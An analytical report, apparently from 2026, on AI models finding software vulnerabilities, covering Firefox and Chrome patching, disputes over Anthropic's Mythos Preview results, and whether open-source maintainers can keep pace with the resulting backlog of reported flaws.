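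Epoch AI's study of Firefox fixes showed that releasing a patch starts a race to update users. Google is testing two security releases a week instead of one. Because people put off restarting their browsers, it is also developing a way to replace parts of Chrome without a full restart. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September. Mozilla normally hides the details of a fixed bug until most users have the update.

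Cloudflare warns against relying on speed alone. Some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication, but if testing for side effects takes a day, they can only meet that target by skipping the tests. Cloudflare recommends barriers that stop an attacker from reaching a flaw or from getting further into the system after using it. Cloudflare sells such barriers, but its reasoning is sound, and the barriers also help against flaws that nobody has found yet.

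### Whether the stock of flaws can run out

Holley makes the larger claim that defenders can eventually find every defect. "The defects are finite," he wrote, because people designed Firefox in separate parts that a person can reason about. But Firefox keeps changing, so whether defenders can find them all depends on how quickly developers add new ones.

Suppose a program's owner removes half of its existing flaws every year. Developers write *n* new flaws a year, and checks before release catch a share *c* of them. The number of flaws settles at *n*(1 − *c*)/0.5, where removals equal additions.

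| New flaws written each year | Share caught before release | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 400 |
| 200 | 80% | 80 |
| 600 | None | 1,200 |
| 600 | 80% | 240 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why AI-written code matters so much here. If AI helps developers write three times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, and nobody checks it before release, the program ends up with more flaws than it had at the start. Checking code before release makes a bigger difference than removing existing flaws faster. With 200 new flaws a year and no checks, an owner who removed every existing flaw each year would still face 200 more the next. Catching 80% of new flaws before release brings the long-run total down to 80.

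Google has some evidence that such checks work. Its tools examine every change to Chrome's code within 24 hours, and in May they stopped more than 20 bugs from reaching users, one of them very serious, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Overhauls Chrome Security With AI* (2026). The number of bugs that got past the checks is just as important but unknown. Chrome also contains more than 2,300 components that other people write, and Google can't check those before their authors release them.

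Firefox doesn't seem to be running out of flaws so far. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they hadn't yet found them all. Firefox 159 came out on 27 October, two weeks after the previous version, with fixes for 167 flaws, 108 of them of high severity. Mozilla's own team had found 102 and OpenAI 41, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory bug it finds instead of grouping them, which by itself raises the number of notices. But its 2025 figure of 20 to 30 a month counted individual bugs, and 167 in one release is far higher.

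In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox (some may be among the 41). Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Grinstead as saying this came "even after further hardening with multiple generations of frontier models". The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that the model also built exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and that 588 of them were new.

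If most of those 81 Firefox flaws are many years old, the supply may still be finite but larger than Holley thought, and each stronger model will find more until none are left. If most came in with recent changes, new flaws are being introduced while Mozilla fixes the existing ones.

In a footnote, Holley worries that AI-written code could make programs too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws could then grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. His argument that the stock of flaws is finite assumes that this doesn't happen. Google is also moving new parts of Chrome to Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. This reduces the number of flaws, whether people or AI write the code.

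### The long-run claim, and the evidence for it

Carlini and colleagues forecast that defenders will eventually gain most, and they cite the history of fuzzers as support. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did. Today fuzzing is a standard part of defence, and the OSS-Fuzz project uses it to secure important open-source software.

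This is one precedent, and it differs from the present case because a fuzzer finds crashes, while Mythos can combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit. Cloudflare considered this ability Mythos's main advance over other models. An attacker with a fuzzer still had to do most of the skilled work, which Mythos might now do for them.

Holley argues that attackers lose an advantage if machines can find every flaw that people can. Attackers have benefited from flaws that only people could find, because an attacker can spend months of expert work looking for a single one, while a defender can't do that for the whole program. Machines that could find these flaws would make discovery easy for both sides, so the attacker's patience would be worth less. As evidence, Mozilla reports that it has seen no type of flaw that a human can find and Mythos can't. It also hasn't seen Mythos find a flaw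 that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

Both are observations about one browser and one model. Holley predicts that later models won't discover entirely new kinds of flaw, and he acknowledges that other commentators disagree. Anthropic goes further and describes a future in which "hacking is far less prevalent". The results from Mozilla, Cloudflare and Google show that well-staffed owners can fix far more flaws than before. This is a necessary step towards that future, but the results don't measure hacking or show what attackers do in the meantime.

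The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Holley in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), but only on the assumption that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly.

### The best defended benefit first

Mozilla, Google and Cloudflare were already among the best-defended organisations in the world. Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, has argued that Mythos could widen the gap between them and everyone else, because unpaid volunteers maintain much of the code that everyone uses. Holley, who shares the concern, said many maintainers have neither access to these tools nor time to act on what the tools find, while executives at some big technology companies expect to reassign thousands of engineers to the work for months.

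This is a serious objection. A water company can't reassign thousands of engineers.

Part of the reply is that repairs spread. A patched browser protects the clerk at an underfunded hospital as well as the engineer at Google, and browsers update with little effort from the user. Makers of industrial equipment also use a lot of open-source code, so a repair to a common library can eventually reach a water pump whose maker has never used an AI tool. But the maker has to adopt the new version, and old equipment may never receive it.

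The tools are also getting cheaper. The systems from DARPA's contest are open source, and by March 2026 the finalists had used them to find 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, whose team came second, said companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model without realising it and get little of value. His company makes one of the cheaper alternatives, but Cloudflare, which doesn't, found that other models caught a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos.

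AI companies have started paying for some of the human work too. Under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, security researchers check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. More than 30 projects have joined, and a first five-day effort produced dozens of accepted patches. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* reports that OpenAI has also announced $1 billion in grants for defenders with limited resources, including providers of essential services.

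Funding and low prices don't guarantee that anyone will use these tools. Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some operators didn't see how the system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted it but couldn't get permission. Work on medical devices has gone better. Trail of Bits and the US health department have fixed many flaws in the devices, working closely with hospitals and suppliers.

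### Conditions for the defensive case

For browsers and large online services, the defensive case depends on owners continuing to find serious flaws before attackers do, and delivering each patch before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes. Mozilla and Google have shown that they can make the repairs, but they will have to do so again with every stronger model, because a head start with Mythos did not remove the flaws that only GPT-6 Cyber could find.

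The stock of undiscovered flaws can shrink only if developers check AI-written code at least as fast as they produce it. A simple test would be to record when each newly discovered flaw entered the code. If stronger models keep finding old flaws but very few recent ones, Holley will probably turn out to be right.

For power, water and hospitals, the defensive case depends on manufacturers scanning and repairing their own products, as Mozilla did. They would have many flaws to find. When the industrial security company Dragos tried one of OpenAI's models on a mock power plant, the model discovered two zero-days in software that engineers use to manage the equipment protecting the grid. That discovery is a defensive opportunity only if the software's maker writes the patches and the power companies install them.

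## The case that both presentations overstate the results

People who fear Claude Mythos Preview and people who welcome it mostly accept Anthropic's account of what it can do. Others don't, because outsiders couldn't check most of it. If Mythos was only slightly better than earlier models, both the warnings to banks and the hopes for Project Glasswing were excessive.

The best-known sceptic is Bruce Schneier, though his position has shifted. Six days after the announcement, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), he called it "very much a PR play" that reporters had repeated uncritically. He also accepted that the new models write working exploits without human help, and he thought those panicking were right about the problem but not its timing. In May, in the interview *Bruce Schneier, Claude Mythos* (2026), he called Mythos both real and marketing.

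By June he was more dismissive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he wrote that the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models is "just not true". He gave no evidence. One reader replied that he couldn't know this without the data he was criticising Anthropic for withholding.

### Whether older models could find the same flaws

Sceptics most often cite evidence from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes a test on two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, one in each of the free operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. He gave eight small or cheap models the exact function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained each flaw, with some explanation of what the code did. All eight noticed the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, which is subtler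 and had gone undetected for 27 years.

Fort then gave six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

Reproducing a discovery when you already know where to look can overstate a model's ability to find vulnerabilities, because the test doesn't count false alarms. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions is flawed, and a model always recognises the flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions. It scores 100% if you test it only on the flawed function. If you run it on the whole program, it produces one real finding and about 500 false alarms, and somebody has to read them all.

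Fort acknowledges that his tests don't show cheap models finding and exploiting such flaws by themselves. He argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search and filter the results, so the system matters more than the model.

Two other security companies tested this and got results that seemed to conflict. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models, including Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, the whole file containing each flaw. None fully identified either flaw in eight attempts. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three attempts.

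The difference probably comes from how Vidoc and Semgrep divided the work. Vidoc had the model split each file into chunks and gave each chunk to a separate agent, so no agent had to search the whole file. Semgrep's results also improved a great deal when it gave the model a single function. Semgrep scored strictly too, giving full marks on the OpenBSD flaw only if the model named all three conditions behind it.

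| Tester | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The flawed function, with hints | Noticed by all 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No full identification | No full identification |
| Semgrep | The flawed function | Right function and type of flaw from three leading models every time | Full identification in at most 4 of 40 attempts |
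| Vidoc | The file, which the model split into chunks | Found by both models every time | Found by Opus 4.6 every time, by GPT-5.4 never |

Vidoc also tested both models on three other programs. Both found the published flaw in one program but got only partial results on the other two, including FFmpeg.

The most ambitious reproduction comes from Theori, which finished third in DARPA's contest and sells a scanner called Xint Code. In *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*, Becker and Martin (2026) report that the scanner, using Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, found all four published Mythos flaws they looked for, though they call one of the four only a probable match. They pointed the scanner at the parts of each program that they knew contained the flaws, rather than at individual functions. In OpenBSD's case, that was about 29,000 lines of code. They defend this by saying that Anthropic also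 searched selected parts of programs, but Anthropic's researchers had to choose those parts without knowing whether they contained flaws.

The scanner also found 12 flaws that Anthropic hadn't published. The paper's summary rates 11 of them high in severity, but its table lists nine. These flaws are better evidence than the reproductions, because nobody could have directed the scanner to them. They show that a good system can make real discoveries with older models, but not that Mythos missed those 12, since Anthropic was keeping nearly all of its findings private. Becker and Martin don't say how many false alarms the scanner raised.

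Accidental overlap is useful evidence for the same reason. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, told podcast host Josh Bressers that he had traced flaws credited to Anthropic and found that other people had already reported some of them. Garrity didn't say how many, and he thought some of those people might have been using Claude.

This evidence weakens the claim that only Mythos could have found these flaws, but it's not a good reason to be less alarmed. If a cheap public model can find them, criminals can use it too, and restricting Mythos protects people less than it seems to. Defenders could also use such a model without waiting for an invitation to Glasswing. Neither Vidoc nor Theori tried to match Mythos at building exploits, where Becker and Martin call the gap between Mythos and Opus 4.6 "staggering".

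### What Epoch AI could measure

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to settle the dispute. It reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the ability to find flaws and the ability to exploit them.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index to compare models that took different tests. It then drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On the earlier trend, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

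The review also explains why some people had thought the two models were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was much weaker than the one Glasswing's partners received in April. Several older tests were also too easy to show a difference, because both models scored close to the maximum. Newer tests, such as ExploitBench, separated them clearly. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit.

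Epoch AI didn't run these tests itself. Many of the scores come from AI companies' own reports, although ExploitBench verified Anthropic's results using full run records that the company supplied. Test scores also don't measure harm. Still, the jump appears on several tests from different organisations, which would be hard to explain as publicity.

Epoch AI found no good test of vulnerability discovery that left the best models much room to improve, so it counted published vulnerabilities instead. In April, the number rated high or critical across 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above.

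A count of published flaws can't show how much of the surge came from Mythos and how much from higher spending. The number of flaws found is the money spent multiplied by the flaws found per dollar, and spending rose just as Mythos arrived because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. Opus 4.6 might have produced much the same surge with ten times the budget.

Several AI scanners had examined the data-transfer tool curl before Mythos did, so the results there hint at how much Mythos adds to earlier tools. Mythos found one real flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", according to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and there may have been little left to find. The 271 fixes in Firefox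 suggest that Mythos adds more than the curl results indicate.

The essay also describes a more direct comparison by XBOW, a security company with early access to Mythos. Mythos did substantially better than GPT-5.5 at finding website flaws by reading the code alone. XBOW still thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most uses. This is one company's private test, and Epoch AI couldn't confirm the details, but it's more evidence than Schneier offered for his denial.

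Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Cloudflare similarly reported fewer hedged findings and clearer steps for reproducing each one. In the invented program with 10,000 functions, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% leaves about 50 mistaken reports to read instead of 500. A model with the lower rate would be far more useful to a small team of maintainers, even if it found exactly the same flaws as the other model.

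None of these measurements covers the equipment in power stations or hospitals. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and David Lie expect Mythos to do worst there, because it learned mostly from popular open-source code. If they are right, AI will be least useful to the defenders who most need help, while an attacker who knows the equipment could still supply the knowledge the model lacks. Their prediction is based on reasoning rather than tests, and the two zero-days that an OpenAI model found in power-grid software are some evidence against it.

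### Who gains from a dramatic result

Anthropic gains attention and a voice in regulation if people believe that Mythos is too dangerous to release, and it gains customers if they believe they can't do without it. Garrity suspects that AI companies' warnings are partly meant to limit competition, and he worries that fear is already driving federal rules. Schneier thinks OpenAI wanted some of the same publicity when it announced, within days, that it would also keep a model from the general public.

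The companies that disputed Anthropic's claims also had products to sell. AISLE launched a scanner in June and claimed it was ten times as cost-efficient as Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* (2026). Vidoc's article recommends the company's own product. Semgrep found that models work best when conventional software first picks out the code worth examining. It makes such software, and admitted that the finding was "not unwelcome".

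Jeffrey Martin, who co-wrote Theori's paper, has made two contrasting arguments, either of which would help to sell a code scanner. In April he argued that companies didn't need Mythos. In a later commentary for Federal News Network, he cited the flaws Mythos had found as proof that America was ahead in discovering vulnerabilities, but warned that it had no strategy for defending against them while China was investing in both attack and defence. He wanted the government to require security testing of any software that runs critical infrastructure.

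Schneier may also have a connection to AISLE, whose experiment was his main evidence in one interview. According to the essay on Mythos's capabilities, which cites LinkedIn, he apparently advises the company. That role is unconfirmed, though Bouček (2026), in *Bruce Schneier*, describes a June event in Prague that AISLE co-hosted and where Schneier spoke with its co-founder. Schneier had also praised AISLE's work in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, before Mythos appeared, so he doesn't doubt that AI can find serious flaws.

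Government agencies also have interests, though there is less evidence that these have distorted anything. DARPA needs successes to justify its programmes, but a wish to exaggerate is unlikely to have caused the error that remains in its contest announcement, because the error makes the patching result look worse than it was.

Most of the people with the skill to test these models work for companies that sell something similar, so their motives can't settle who is right, but they do help readers judge which statements to trust. Becker and Martin had strong commercial reasons to play down Mythos's lead in building exploits, so their admission that the lead is large deserves more weight than their claim that customers can do without the model.

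### What secrecy protects

Anthropic argued that describing the flaws would be irresponsible because almost none of them had a patch yet, and that is a good reason to withhold details.

The argument doesn't cover everything Schneier and Lie asked for. They wanted independent audits and overall performance figures, above all the rate at which Mythos flags sound code as flawed. An attacker couldn't use that rate to find a flaw.

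Anthropic did offer a partial substitute. For many unpublished findings, it released a hash, a short code computed from the report's text. Changing the report would change the code, so anyone can check that a report is the original, but only if Anthropic eventually publishes it. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it released the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious. Garrity complained that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 27 disclosed flaws when he had traced about 85 through other public records, and that the company hadn't updated it for two months. Since the missing flaws were already public, this looks more like neglect than concealment.

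Outsiders did see some of the evidence. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by April, and their severity ratings were within one level of the model's 98% of the time, which suggests that few of the flaws were imaginary. But Anthropic paid the contractors, and a second copy of Mythos had already filtered the reports, so the figure is weak evidence about the model's raw output. AISI, which ran its own tests, called Mythos a "step up" over earlier models.

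Doubts about Mythos also matter less as newer models overtake it. By December, OpenAI's models had beaten a much harder simulated network, and one of them had found 81 serious flaws in Firefox after Mythos had searched it. Schneier expected something like this, writing in April that the big change might have come six months earlier or might come six months later, but would arrive before people were ready.

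### What the sceptics would have to show

Schneier's denial would be justified if an older model, given the same programs and budget and no hints, found about as many real flaws as Mythos Preview without raising more false alarms. The reproductions don't show this, because the testers knew where the flaws were, and XBOW's comparison suggests the opposite.

Even a model that was no better at finding flaws would be more dangerous if it could turn many more of them into exploits, and Epoch AI's review leaves little doubt that Mythos could. To show that the alarm was excessive, sceptics would also have to show that this ability makes little difference outside the laboratory, perhaps because attackers can't get such models or already have easier ways in.

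The complaint that the defensive benefits were overstated would be right if most of the flaws Anthropic reported were in software that hardly anyone runs, or if maintainers couldn't fix them fast enough to protect anybody.

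## Whether repairs keep pace with discovery

AI vulnerability discovery helps defenders only if somebody repairs the flaws before attackers use them. How often that happens is the first factual question that those who see a threat, those who see an opportunity and those who think both are exaggerated disagree about. The evidence is now sufficient to answer part of that question for open-source software.

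### When a backlog grows and when it becomes dangerous

If valid findings arrive faster than maintainers can repair them, the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows by the difference. Suppose researchers report 100 valid findings a week to maintainers who can repair 40. The backlog grows by 60 a week and reaches 780 after 13 weeks. Even if the reports then stopped, the maintainers would need another 19.5 weeks to clear it.

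A long queue doesn't hurt users by itself, because the flaws were there before anyone reported them and coordinated disclosure keeps the reports private. Unless a report leaks, the harm depends on how often attackers find the queued flaws independently.

The best-known estimate of how often other people find and disclose the flaws in a stockpile predates AI discovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that one group of developers had collected between 2002 and 2016. Others had found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in a given stockpile after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

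If attackers rediscover 5.7% of flaws a year at a steady rate, they would find about 1.5% in three months (1 − 0.943^(1/4)), or about 11 of the 780 flaws in the queue. RAND's own 90-day figure gives about 7. If they rediscover 50% a year, the same calculation gives about 124, over ten times as many from a queue of the same length.

These totals assume that all 780 flaws stay open for the whole three months. If no new reports arrive and maintainers repair 40 flaws a week in random order until the queue is empty, attackers find about 9 flaws before they are repaired at the lower rate and about 93 at the higher rate. Maintainers could reduce these numbers further by starting with the flaws that attackers are most likely to find.

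Nobody has measured the current rate of rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only when someone made the flaw public. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that this method can't detect when other governments or criminals find the same flaw and keep it secret, which is what worries critics of secret stockpiles. The true rate may have been higher than their estimate even then.

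Ablon and Bogart suggested that the overlap was low partly because exploit developers and people who publish flaws look for different things with different techniques. AI weakens that explanation, since an attacker and a defender may now run similar models over the same public code. In November 2026 Anthropic reported seeing more rediscovery and wrote that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, which doesn't include a rate of rediscovery.

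Anthropic's public ledger of findings contains a little direct evidence of rediscovery. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. That was 9% of the 202 fixed flaws then listed in the ledger, or just under 1% of the roughly 2,300 reported ones. The larger share would imply a much higher rate than RAND's, because the flaws had probably gone unreported for months at most, but the smaller share wouldn't. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, had already noted an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. These were rediscoveries by defenders, so they show that independent searches overlap, but not how often attackers find the same flaws.

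### What two queue models add

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, June 2026) models a company as a network of systems, each with hidden flaws, a backlog of known ones and a limited capacity for repair. In the model, AI multiplies the speed at which people find the hidden flaws. As in the invented example, the backlog stays under control only while findings that need action arrive more slowly than people can deal with them.

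In Faghani's model, though, the number of findings depends on how many hidden flaws are left. Suppose the software in the example contains 2,600 hidden flaws, developers add no new ones, and researchers start by finding 100 a week. As the flaws run out, the weekly total falls, dropping below the maintainers' capacity of 40 around week 24. The backlog peaks then at about 610 and clears around week 58. But if developers add more than 40 new flaws a week and researchers keep finding them, the backlog never clears. A backlog that grows for several months is therefore compatible with Holley's prediction that defenders will eventually run out of flaws to fix.

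In this model, an overloaded team also gets worse at identifying urgent flaws, which does further damage. Attackers may also work faster. Faghani measures the dangerous period as the time needed to repair a flaw minus the time needed to build an exploit for it. Ablon and Bogart put the median time to build an exploit at 22 days. At that speed, if an attacker and a defender find a flaw on the same day and the repair takes 30 days, the dangerous period lasts 8 days. If AI makes exploit building ten times as fast and the repair time stays the same, the period lasts about 28 days.

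Faghani simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps. To compare remedies, he sped up discovery eightfold in a network where a few central systems have most of the connections. With no remedy, the spread of break-ins reached 0.84 on the paper's scale. Doubling repair capacity reduced it to 0.59. Weakening the links between systems by 60%, roughly what a company does when it divides its network, reduced it only to 0.79. Combining the two remedies reduced it to 0.55.

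Faghani writes in the abstract that dividing such a network can limit the spread more effectively than faster repair alone, but faster repair did much better in the paper's table of results. Neither the claim nor the results are good evidence about a real company, because the inputs are invented and Faghani treats the simulation as a check on how the model behaves.

The second model, from October, follows each flaw from the moment a programmer creates it. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, assume that defenders take a random time to find the flaw and then put it in a repair queue. Meanwhile, each attacker attracts others, uses the flaw and leaves, so the number of attackers grows at the rate each attracts newcomers minus the rate each leaves.

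Cosandal and colleagues calculate the average number of times attackers use a flaw before defenders patch it. That average is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and the effective patching rate, which is repair capacity minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. A team working near capacity has little time left to work down its queue. In this kind of queue, a team that can repair 40 flaws a week and receives 39 takes an average of one week to finish each one, including the wait. If it receives 20, the average is about eight hours.

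| Rate in the worked example | Without AI | AI doubles both sides' abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average uses of each flaw before a patch | 34 | No finite average |

AI doubles the rate at which attackers attract others, from 0.4 to 0.8, while they still leave at a rate of 0.25, so their growth rate more than triples, from 0.15 to 0.55. Defenders can easily patch flaws fast enough to keep up with this growth, but they can't find them fast enough. The average use of a flaw has no finite value because a few flaws that defenders take a very long time to find draw a very large number of attackers, not because attackers use every flaw endlessly.

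This depends on attackers multiplying forever, which is impossible when the software has a limited number of users. In the paper's other version of the model, interest in a flaw fades with time and the average stays finite. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that repair is always the slow step. Cosandal and colleagues also prove that a defender with a fixed budget should keep the discovery rate and the effective patching rate equal, so moving money from finding flaws to fixing them helps only until the two rates match.

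### Anthropic's open-source figures in May

Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects provides the most detailed public record of what happens to AI findings. The company first published figures on 22 May 2026, about six weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

By then the model had produced 23,019 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as both real and serious. Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws by applying the second percentage to all 6,202, which assumes that the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones.

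The model's severity ratings matched reviewers' judgments more closely in April than in May. In April, contractors gave the same rating as the model on 89% of a sample of 198 reports. In May, reviewers downgraded nearly a third of the real flaws that the model had rated serious.

Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. The 530 included 175 unconfirmed flaws, which only the model had rated and no outside firm had checked. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them.

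Counting flaws of every severity gives different totals. The next day, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the dashboard's wording to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). He pointed out that the dashboard used "disclosed" to mean reported to maintainers, not made public. By that definition, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97.

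The same progress can therefore look respectable or dismal:

| Patched | Out of | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 14% |
| 97 | 1,596 flaws of any severity reported to maintainers | 6% |
| 97 | 23,019 candidates | 0.4% |

Either of the first two rows is a better measure of how maintainers respond to reports than the last row. The last row mostly measures how much checking Anthropic had left to do, since maintainers had heard about only 7% of the candidates. The Decoder (2026) wrote that only 97 of 23,019 "vulnerabilities" had patches, which is a factual error because it counts unchecked candidates as confirmed flaws.

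The best-known figure, from April, has the same weakness. Anthropic wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were unpatched, but nobody had yet reported most of them, and maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about. The corresponding figure in May was 99.6%, so a reader following only this percentage would have seen no progress. The House members who quoted it to the National Cyber Director had good reason to ask for a better way of handling reports, but it is weak evidence of how quickly maintainers work.

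Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allowed before publication. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for the patches and probably misses some. It also acknowledged the "genuine problem" that it was adding reports to a system that already had too many.

The company also reported that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. With a fix rate of 14%, most flaws have no repair time yet, so the average presumably covers only those that have been patched.

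### From May to November

Garrity checked the ledger again in September. Anthropic's models had produced 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger. These consisted of 202 fixed flaws, 2,096 that Anthropic had reported without confirming a fix, 191 that it apparently hadn't reported yet, 245 withdrawn entries and 2 duplicates. Garrity emphasised that only 0.8% of all findings had been fixed, but the share was 9% among those that maintainers had heard about.

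Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, more than twice as many as its ledger did at the same time. Garrity suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. The mismatch makes any precise fix rate from that month doubtful.

Garrity also questioned Anthropic's figure that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But a withdrawal isn't necessarily a false alarm, since Anthropic withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known, or even if someone edits the text. Anthropic's figure is still generous, because it counts as real both duplicates and flaws that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the flaws that Claude and the maintainers both rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. If the maintainers are right,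 the queue is less dangerous than Anthropic's totals suggest.

The newest figures come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November. They cover flaws of every severity and findings from several Claude models.

| Flaws of any severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
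| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The fix rate doubled, and the backlog tripled. Someone could accurately cite the higher fix rate to present the results as an opportunity, or the larger backlog to present them as a threat.

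The backlog is the better guide to whether repairs are keeping pace. Over the 23 weeks between the two counts, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week, while the number patched grew by about 23 a week. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog of 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

That estimate is rough. Some of the 4,458 are false alarms, some are flaws maintainers have decided not to fix, and others are too minor to matter much. Anthropic also removed many duplicates before the November count, which lowered its total of reported flaws. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so they have to do more of the checking themselves.

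Anthropic's first reason for the low number of patches largely no longer applies. By late August, the 90 days had passed for every flaw it had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, they would cover only 39% of them. Unannounced repairs can't easily explain the gap either. If Anthropic had missed two patches for every one it found, the true fix rate in November would still have been only 37%.

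The overload it described looks like the main explanation. The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November, which supports this. Maintainers had had little time to reply to some of the newest reports, but the number without a reply rose from 145 to 1,452.

Anthropic's own programme also had a backlog. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, while only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. The difference includes duplicates, but Anthropic says that it and the firms have confirmed many flaws that they lack the capacity to report. Hiring more reviewers would reduce this backlog but add to the one maintainers face.

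These numbers exclude software owned by Glasswing's partners, where repairs have generally been faster. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That total comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the real total is at least five times higher. The 129,000 figure is by far the programme's largest discovery total, but CNA doesn't report how many of these flaws the partners repaired, so it doesn't show whether they are keeping up.

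### What maintainers can absorb

Anthropic sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each. A company with a security team could regard that as a modest number, but a volunteer also has to read reports from everyone else. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites curl's lead developer as saying that security reports to the project had doubled in a year. ITPro reports that VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026 by November, more than twice the total for 2025. The Glasswing partners alone found more than that, so VulnCheck's count must omit many of their findings.

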